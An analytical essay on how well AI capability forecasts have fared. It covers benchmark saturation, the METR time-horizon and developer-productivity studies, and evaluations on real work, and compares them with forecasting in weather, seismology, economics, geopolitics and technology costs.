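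Careful review can find faulty tasks, as METR's did, so these errors are easier to fix than saturation. Every test with a fixed set of questions will saturate if AI keeps improving.

### Research papers about older models

Many people learn what AI can do from academic studies. Gringras and Salahshoor examined whether those studies tested up-to-date models. They searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. For the 12,668 they could score, they used Epoch AI's combined capability index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

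The median paper's model was 10.45 index points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

The true gap may be smaller. Only 18% of the papers whose full text the team examined gave test dates, so the team estimated most dates. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.5 points. This may be because the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or because researchers who report dates also take more care to test new models.

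Other omissions don't depend on estimated dates. Only 21% of full-text papers on reasoning models said whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, although each study had tested particular models. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not realise that the study used a small, cheap model with no tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change. Out-of-date evidence would still tend to make readers' forecasts too low, as most of the recent misses have been. It is also an institutional problem with an easy remedy, since journals could require authors to state the model, date and settings they used. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for this.

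### Tasks without an answer key

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so human performance is of little use as an upper reference point and evaluators need longer tasks. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive, and Lee points out that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt one lasting several weeks.

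The remaining weaknesses are mostly in work that a program can't grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its researchers did not find the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, so developers may have improved models fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

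Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, made a related objection to the original time-horizon tasks. METR itself had listed ways these tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. That goes too far, because horizons on these tasks do show real gains in programming. But a time-horizon forecast can't be used to predict how AI will affect work unless someone has measured how the two are related.

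### What happened when developers used AI

METR tested that relationship directly in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of about five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each one. They also asked the developers and outside experts to forecast the tools' effect.

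| Source | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The economists expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 61 minutes with it, but it took 119. The slowdown might have been small, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, but all three groups of forecasters had expected a large time saving.

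The developers' estimate afterwards is the most worrying figure in the table, because they had just done the work and still believed that AI had saved them time. Only a controlled measurement revealed the mistake. People who can't tell whether a tool has helped them can't correct their forecasts from experience, and surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may contain the same error.

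The slowdown seems surprising because the best models at the time of the trial could complete about half of METR's one-hour tasks. Part of the explanation is that METR bases its task times on how long a new hire or freelance contractor would take without knowing the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to resolve a small set of issues in METR's own code. A task that takes a newcomer an hour might therefore take the developers in the trial ten minutes, and explaining it to an AI tool and checking the result could easily take longer.

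The result no longer describes AI well. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

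Those figures are probably too low because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR now considers the estimates weak evidence of the size of the gain.

Another design compares two AI models, so no one has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single, easily scored task, and it measured only the gain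 from one model to the next. Repeating it with each new generation of models could show whether higher benchmark scores bring similar gains in what people get done.

### Freelance projects and research jobs

Some newer tests give AI jobs that people are paid to do. Mazeika and colleagues introduced one of them, the *Remote Labor Index*, in October 2025. It consists of real freelance projects, and an agent's score is the share on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%.

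Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3%, which means the success rate had doubled about four times in 13 months. A forecast based on the 2.5% result that AI would stay useless for freelance work for years would have been badly wrong. However, the same table gives only about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also ran at a high-effort setting, so this measurement, too, depends partly on the computing budget.

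In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its staff's jobs and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

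The test also found a gap between two models that score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of Epoch AI's standard, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. A forecast based on the index would have missed this gap, though one employer's tasks can't show which model is better in general. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks graded by AI.

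METR has also tried comparing costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test based on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of time for each 1% improvement, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. The two best models made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models made none. The project had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so few easy improvements remained, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

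### Errors in both directions

The largest body of data on real work comes from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed its researchers' tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

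Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's agents completed a little under half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while METR's November update reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. Naam adds that the length of task agents could do inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

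Some of this gap may come from measuring task length differently. OpenAI's tasks belong to people who know the code and the project, while METR times people who don't. If newcomers take five to 18 times as long as insiders, a 27-hour METR task would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours, which is about the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle. The conversion relies on a few issues from one organisation, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

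Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four percentages gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. If that difference is real, forecasts that extend METR's trend will overestimate progress in real research by more each year. But four percentages are weak evidence, and researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved.

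Forecasters have also underestimated progress, or at least believed they had. In January 2026 Cotra, the author of Biological Anchors, forecast the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. In March, after METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". METR's estimate was very imprecise, though.

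In November METR reported 27 hours, close to Cotra's original median. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so part of the apparent accuracy may come from the new version. Part of the apparent error in March may also have been noise. Cotra's forecast could turn out to be nearly right or clearly too low, depending on which set of tasks is used to judge it.

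## What other forecasting fields show about difficulty and discipline

The record of AI forecasts is too short to show whether they miss because the subject is hard or because forecasting practice is poor. Other fields have made forecasts for decades, and in some of them we can tell the two causes apart. Seismologists, for example, test their forecasts very strictly and still can't predict individual large earthquakes. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI timeline models to face the scrutiny that is normal in climate modelling, intelligence forecasting and macroeconomics. But scrutiny doesn't guarantee accuracy, since economists have examined their own forecasts for decades and still miss most recessions.

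### Weather: daily checks and steady gains

Meteorologists compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day, all over the world. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, call this a fundamental advantage over many other sciences, because forecasters know where they failed and can test whether a change helps.

One common measure of weather forecasts uses the long-run average as a naive baseline. Forecasters predict the height at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value, then subtract the average height for that place and season. They correlate these predicted departures from the average with the real ones. Someone who always forecasts the average predicts no departures and gets no credit. A forecast is useful if the correlation is above 60% and very accurate if it is above 80%. Meteorologists also use the "no change"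 baseline, which they call persistence.

By this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Big Think quotes researchers who say that a modern five-day forecast is as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980. That gain of four days in roughly four decades is about the same pace.

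Daily checking was only one cause of these gains. Bauer and colleagues credit better modelling of small-scale processes such as cloud formation, better estimates of the atmosphere's starting state, and running many slightly different forecasts to measure uncertainty. Southern Hemisphere forecasts show how much data mattered. They used to be clearly worse than northern ones, although meteorologists checked both in the same way. The gap closed after 1999, when forecasting centres learned to make much better use of satellite observations.

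Researchers checked a six-day forecast for Europe that went badly wrong in February 2014 and traced part of the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast with conditions in that area held close to what had happened, the error over Europe fell by about half. Forecasters could not have done this at the time, so that half of the error came from missing data, not carelessness.

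Weather forecasters cannot eliminate all errors, because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. Bauer and colleagues put the limit on forecasting at one to two weeks ahead for most high-impact weather and about a month for large-scale patterns.

### Earthquakes: strict tests of a hard subject

In 1985, American seismologists gave a 95% chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike near Parkfield, California, by early 1993. Similar earthquakes had struck there about every 22 years since 1857. The next one came in 2004. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, cite this failure as one reason seismologists now doubt that faults generally break at regular intervals.

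Seismologists have since adopted some of the strictest testing rules in any forecasting field. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) began in California in 2007. Its four testing centres were evaluating more than 400 models and model versions, according to *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018). Researchers must fully specify their forecasts in advance, and everyone agrees beforehand on the region, data and scoring. CSEP prefers to test models against future earthquakes rather than past ones because modellers may build known features of the past into their models, even unconsciously.

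*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) explains that in California, research groups gave their code to a testing centre, which ran every model each day with the same earthquake data. CSEP has published the forecasts and the software for scoring them, so anyone can repeat the evaluation.

Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, scored 51,625 of these next-day forecasts against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between 2007 and 2018. Of the 21 main models, 20 forecast a total number of earthquakes consistent with the real one, and 15 forecast consistent locations. The result for totals comes from a test that allows for clustering. Only two models passed a version that treats earthquakes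 as independent events. Earthquakes do cluster, so the clustering test is fairer, but it also accepts a wider range of outcomes.

Every available forecast was too low on the days when four of the main earthquake sequences began. Most models did well over the following two weeks, because one earthquake raises the chance of others nearby and aftershocks die away in a fairly regular pattern. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that during major aftershock sequences, such models give probabilities 100 to 1,000 times higher than models that ignore timing. But if the usual chance of an earthquake in an area is 1 in 100,000 per day, even a 1,000-fold increase only raises it to 1%.

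Poor testing therefore can't explain why seismologists fail to predict individual large earthquakes. It is less clear whether anyone ever could do so. When *Nature* hosted a debate on the question in 1999, some seismologists thought decades of failed searches for warning signs had nearly settled it, while others blamed the failures on limited observations and too little research.

### Separating the limit from the loss

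Zhuang and Sornette offer a way to state this question exactly. They score a forecast by its average log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. In slightly simplified form, they write

R − T = (R − L) + (L − T)

Here R is the loss from treating events as completely random, L is the loss of the best current model, and T is the loss of someone who knows every true probability. R − T is the total predictability, R − L is the part the model captures, and L − T is the part it misses.

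Suppose a coin lands heads 25% of the time. Someone who assumes the coin is fair has an average log loss of 0.693, and someone who knows the true chance has a loss of 0.562. A forecaster who says 40% has a loss of 0.612, which is 0.081 better than assuming a fair coin, out of a possible improvement of 0.131. Better knowledge or practice could remove the other 0.050, but nothing could reduce the average loss below 0.562.

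For earthquakes or recessions nobody knows T, so nobody can calculate what forecasters are missing. A partial clue is a loss lower than the forecaster's own probabilities imply. If the coin's true chance were 40%, the third forecaster's average loss would be 0.673. The real loss is lower, so the coin is more predictable than the forecaster assumed. Zhuang and Sornette suggest that some earthquake models forecast real earthquakes better than earthquakes simulated from the models themselves, probably because real faults limit where earthquakes happen in ways the models leave out.

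### Recessions: regular forecasts that miss the turn

Economists publish growth forecasts on a fixed schedule, and official statistics soon show how accurate the forecasts were. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, and the table shows how many of these recessions forecasters predicted.

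| Date of forecast | Average of private forecasters | International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 of 153 | 6 of 153 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 |

Someone who never forecast a recession would have been right in 88.3% of country-years. Private forecasts made in April of the year before were right slightly less often, in 88.1%, because they also included eight recessions that did not happen.

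That comparison is a little unfair, because these were forecasts of growth, not of the chance of a recession. An economist who sees a 30% risk of recession may reasonably forecast positive growth. Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon (2025), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries*, report that researchers have increasingly turned to models that estimate the risk of a downturn, because forecasters have struggled to predict exactly when one will happen. Still, the growth forecasts made in April of the year before a recession were too high by 5.85 percentage points on average.

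An and colleagues consider two explanations for why forecasters miss recessions, and these closely match technical immaturity and institutional weakness. Forecasters may lack the information to predict recessions, or they may lack the incentive, for instance because a false alarm would damage their reputation. Forecasters also underestimated strong booms, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that the main problem is a lack of information. The IMF and private forecasters made nearly the same errors, although they face different pressures.

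Forecasters also updated too slowly. They cut their growth figures in a series of small steps, and one cut tended to follow another. If they had used each piece of news fully when it arrived, the next revision would have been as likely to go up as down. The IMF's own forecasts showed the same pattern, so it was not just an effect of averaging many forecasters who update at different times. A reviewer could therefore have improved the forecasts somewhat, but nothing suggests that this would have been enough to predict most of the recessions.

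### World events: better practice without new theory

The clearest evidence that practice can matter comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily.

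Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe the Good Judgment Project's methods in *Superforecasting* (2015). About an hour of training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and people working in teams were about 23% more accurate than those working alone. The project assigned people to training and teams at random, so the gains did not come just from better forecasters choosing to take part. Each year it also selected the top 2% of its forecasters, who were the original superforecasters.

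The project then combined the answers, giving more weight to people with good records, and moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. This last step helps because each person has only part of the evidence, so their average is usually too cautious. One simple version squares the odds, which turns 70% into 84%. The project's combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

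Ordinary forecasting methods had wasted much of the information already available, so none of this required a new theory of politics. However, most of the questions resolved within a year, so the tournaments are much weaker evidence about forecasts for several years ahead.

### Technology costs: a trend with random shocks

Technology costs are the closest comparison to AI capabilities, since both depend on research and investment. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple forecasting rule on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. For each past year, they predicted later costs from only the six most recent years of cost data, then compared the predictions with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

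They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. Each shock permanently shifts the starting point for the next year, so errors accumulate. The forecast simply continues the average change over the last m years. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of K², is

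[(m − 1) / (m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and the term τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. The second is larger when τ is greater than m, so forecasters who look further ahead than their data go back should worry more about misjudging the trend than about future shocks. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 33 yearly changes |
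|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

Real errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks partly carry over from one year to the next. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones at almost every horizon. The match is somewhat less impressive because they chose the amount of carry-over to fit those same errors.

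The method gives a range of likely outcomes as well as a central forecast. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year, but their price had varied a lot around that trend. Farmer and Lafond therefore estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Their test slightly overstated the method's accuracy because it left out 13 technologies whose full records showed no clear improvement. A forecaster partway through those records would not have known to exclude them. The test also covers costs, which people can measure in dollars for decades, while AI benchmarks rarely last more than a few years.

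Knowing more about the causes of progress has improved forecasts only a little so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this rule with Wright's law, which predicts cost from the total amount produced. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction.

Farmer and Lafond also mention that, for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. This was a clear failure of practice, because although one miss might be bad luck, anyone who compared the earlier forecasts with the final costs could have seen the pattern.

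### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain patterns, and people must be able to learn those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

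The table applies the two conditions roughly to the five fields.

| Field | Regular patterns | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Strong for a week or two | Within days |
| Earthquakes | Strong for aftershocks, weak for large shocks | Daily for small shocks, after decades for large ones |
| Recessions | Weak near turning points | Yearly, but few recessions |
| World events | Moderate over several months | Within months |
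| Technology costs | Fairly steady trends | Yearly |

Recessions show why frequent scoring may not be enough. They occurred in about one country-year in eight or nine, so an economist who followed one country for 35 years would see about four. Most of the economist's feedback would come from ordinary years, when a forecast of ordinary growth works well.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about human judgement. A statistical model can find patterns too weak for a person to notice, and it can learn from many countries or technologies at once. But like a person, it needs patterns to find and outcomes to learn from.

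### Signs of maturing and signs of discipline

A forecasting field is maturing if its errors shrink relative to a naive baseline at the same horizon. A simple way to measure this is

skill = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error)

Suppose forecasters' average error falls from 10 points to 6, while the error of a "no change" forecast falls from 20 points to 12. The forecasters' skill, measured as the percentage by which their error is smaller than that of the "no change" forecast, is 50% both times. The questions became easier, and the forecasters did not improve. This comparison requires the same forecast horizon both times because shorter-range forecasts are usually easier.

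The other sign of maturing is that stated ranges contain the outcome as often as forecasters claim they will. Forecasters can achieve this just by widening their ranges, which makes their forecasts more honest but no more accurate. A maturing field should therefore show both signs.

A new method is evidence that a field is maturing only once someone has tested it. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that some newer Italian models of earthquake shaking did no better than older ones, even though the newer models' developers had more data. In California, by contrast, newer earthquake models tended to improve on the baseline more than older ones did, which is modest evidence of progress.

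Discipline is about what forecasters and their institutions do, whether or not the forecasts are accurate. The fields above suggest five signs of it.

| Practice | Problem it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Forecasters record forecasts in advance, with resolution rules | They reinterpret a vague forecast after the event |
| Someone scores the forecasts against naive baselines | Easy questions make forecasters look skilled |
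| Outsiders rerun the method | Coding mistakes and hidden adjustments survive |
| Forecasters disclose their data | Nobody can check the inputs |
| Forecasters correct their methods after misses | The same error returns |

Discipline makes mistakes easier to find, though it does not prevent them. Bayona and colleagues found that one Californian model's files gave a long-term earthquake rate more than 4,000 times the rate reported for the model, and they recommended a review of its code. They could detect the discrepancy because CSEP had kept every forecast. But even a disciplined field can be slow to learn from its records, as this evaluation appeared in 2026, eight years after the last forecast.

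### The counterfactual question

These signs describe a whole field over many years. A more useful test for a particular miss is whether any method available at the time, carefully applied, would have come close to the actual outcome. If so, better practice could have prevented much of the error. If not, the forecast was probably hard given what was known then.

Financial analysts test trading strategies with a method called walk-forward validation. They make a past forecast again using only the information available on its original date, then score it against what happened next. Saks (2026) recommends this method in *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published critique of AI timeline forecasts.

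Hindsight can still affect the choice of method. If a reviewer tries 20 old methods, and each has an independent 10% chance of coming close by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Saks warns about the same problem in finance, where the best of 200 tested strategies will have an excellent past record even if none of them works. The reviewer should therefore choose the method for a reason that forecasters could have given at the time, then test it on many cases, including ones where the original forecast was right.

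Experts could probably have forecast US nuclear costs better by adjusting their estimates for earlier overruns. Forecasters could not have avoided about half of the error in the 2014 European weather forecast, because correcting it in the rerun required observations that nobody had. In other cases, a company could have avoided an error that outsiders could not, because it had the necessary data but did not publish it.

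### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The atmosphere follows the same physical laws as in 1950, so lessons from old weather forecasts still apply. CSEP's earthquake models ran for up to 11 years without new parameters, and most still forecast a reasonable total number of earthquakes. But AI developers change their methods every few months, so by the time anyone can score a three-year forecast, the systems it was about may be obsolete.

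Long-range forecasters also have fewer forecasts to score. In ten years, meteorologists can score about 730 five-day forecasts that don't overlap, but someone forecasting two years ahead can score only five. Seismologists have the same problem with 50-year hazard models, and Schorlemmer and colleagues suggest testing the parts of such a model separately. Farmer and Lafond dealt with short records by pooling data on 53 technologies, which required assuming that all of them follow the same type of random process. AI forecasters could use either approach, but pooling helps less when many of the pooled measures respond to the same breakthrough.

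Forecasts may also influence AI progress, whereas they have no effect on earthquakes. An optimistic forecast can attract investment that speeds up research, and an alarming one can lead to regulation that slows it down. Economists have long faced this problem, since a central bank that believes a recession warning may cut interest rates and prevent the recession. The warning then looks like a false alarm, although it was useful.

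Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that depend on stated conditions, such as investment levels or policies. A forecaster might give one probability if governments restrict large training runs and another if they don't. Reviewers could then score the forecast for the policy that governments chose, but they could not check the other forecast.

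## How AI capability forecasts are produced, checked and used

AI forecasters have adopted some habits of older forecasting fields, but unevenly. In RAND's 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues call the infrastructure for forecasting human-level AI "immature". They cite a lack of resolved cases, a lack of systematic outside checks, and benchmarks that quickly stop being useful. In weather forecasting and macroeconomics, by contrast, competing research groups and national agencies have refined their models for decades.

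Sarma and colleagues think part of the problem is scientific, because the field lacks shared standards of evidence. But most of their proposals would change institutions. They want funders to support forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, and to have independent teams rerun the main timeline models, challenge their assumptions and build rival models. They also want evaluators who work outside the AI companies and replace benchmarks faster than developers can tune models to them.

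Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote most of the review's draft, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. The models' developers are among the companies whose progress the review discusses, although it recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of such companies. RAND disclosed the arrangement, and nothing suggests that it changed the conclusions. But the researchers missed at least one error, a misreading of a survey question about the automation of labour.

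The finding about outside checks also needs some qualification, because Crox had already updated Davidson's model and titotal had found flaws in the AI 2027 model. But these were separate efforts by individuals, and no institution was responsible for making sure they happened.

### Recording

Forecasting platforms and expert panels record each forecast with its date and the rule for resolving it. Company leaders usually make predictions in essays and interviews, often without a probability or a resolution rule.

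Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is unusually specific. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term using an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The essay describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and do anything a person can do through a computer. By late 2026 AI had proved unsolved theorems, but the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees on every task Epoch tested. The definition doesn't specify how many fields count as "most", so reasonable judges could disagree in 2027 about whether the prediction came true.

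An earlier prediction had the same weakness. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic, but it was far from true across the software industry. A rule stating whose code counted would have settled whether the prediction came true.

People who dismiss predictions are forecasting too. When Eric Schmidt predicted the breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recalls. A record that included only predictions of fast progress would count Schmidt's success but omit Marcus's mistake.

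Researchers could also record more of their predictions. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) argues that AI conferences and journals should require preregistration, which means publishing a prediction and the planned test before running the experiment. Otherwise, readers can't tell a prediction from an explanation the researcher thought of afterwards. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few papers compared with the main conference. Researchers in other fields report that preregistration makes projects longer and more stressful, though most still recommend it.

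AI companies also make forecasts that the public never sees. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists forecasts of measurements of future models among the internal data Anthropic shared. The company may well score these forecasts itself, but outsiders can't learn from the results.

### Scoring

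Several forecasters now grade their own forecasts publicly. FRI's panel scores its members, Metaculus runs tournaments with quarterly prizes, and Todd and AI 2027 have published reviews of their own forecasts. The longest-running example is the annual State of AI Report, whose *The Calls We Got Right* counts 69 graded predictions since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. The strict hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions.

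These percentages show little about skill, because the predictions came without probabilities. A forecaster who is right about half the time may be excellent if the predictions were bold, or poor if they were safe. The grading also involves judgement. One prediction was that investors would put more than $100 million into dedicated AI alignment organisations within a year. The report counts Anthropic's $450 million fundraising in 2023 as fulfilling it, although Anthropic also builds commercial models. The report does give reasons for its grades, so readers can change any they disagree with and recalculate the total.

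Nobody does this regularly for company leaders. Todd's October 2026 review comes closest, and it finds that they were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18 months. Under that rule, the leader's date would be up to a year too early, whereas the median expert on FRI's panel was more than four years too late on FrontierMath.

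Todd chose this correction after the events, so it would need testing on new predictions. Leaders' accuracy is also hard to interpret because they can see unreleased models, and their predictions about their own company partly describe its plans. They may also gain financially from optimism. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Expectations of rapid progress could help to justify its valuation. But this incentive doesn't make a forecast wrong, and forecasters without it made larger errors over the past 18 months.

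Listing on a stock exchange may make an AI company somewhat more careful about its public statements. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed a delay in training the company's next model about a month before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. It accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is greater for false statements of fact than for honest forecasts that turn out wrong.

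### Outside review

Other sciences have found many errors by repeating published work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and got a significant result in the same direction for only 36% of them. They also describe an influential 2010 economics paper reporting that growth falls sharply once a country's debt passes a certain level. Supporters of spending cuts used the paper, but researchers who later tried to reproduce it found missing data and calculation errors. Governments could make the same mistake by acting on an AI forecast before anyone has checked it.

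METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most extensive outside review so far of how much AI is speeding up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined training measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Zvi reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research.

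This was faster than many people expected. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. These estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but the top of Greenblatt's range barely reaches METR's.

The public can't check METR's work, though, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and state whether the removals mattered, but it says that readers must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make the report harder to check. McCandlish cited commercial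 reasons for them, as well as the risk of helping other developers move faster.

Fuller disclosure would still have left some uncertainty, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Even people with excellent access found the pace of progress hard to measure, which suggests that technical immaturity is part of the explanation.

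### How missing information distorts forecasts

Outsiders often have to forecast from figures whose origins they don't fully know. In the best-known case, OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Many forecasts started from that score, which was about 25%, compared with 2% for the best earlier model.

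OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it trained o3 on the problems. But forecasters who didn't know about the access could not decide how much to trust the score. That decision matters because leaving out the o3 result raises a straight-line forecast for the end of 2026 by more than 20 points. Developer funding is less of a problem when readers know about it from the start. Ho and colleagues, for example, disclosed in their paper that Google DeepMind funded their work combining benchmarks into one index.

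In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model the company released. Meta had labelled the entry "experimental", but critics accused it of manipulating the leaderboard. The score was a misleading basis for predicting the released model's performance or extending the trend in Meta's models.

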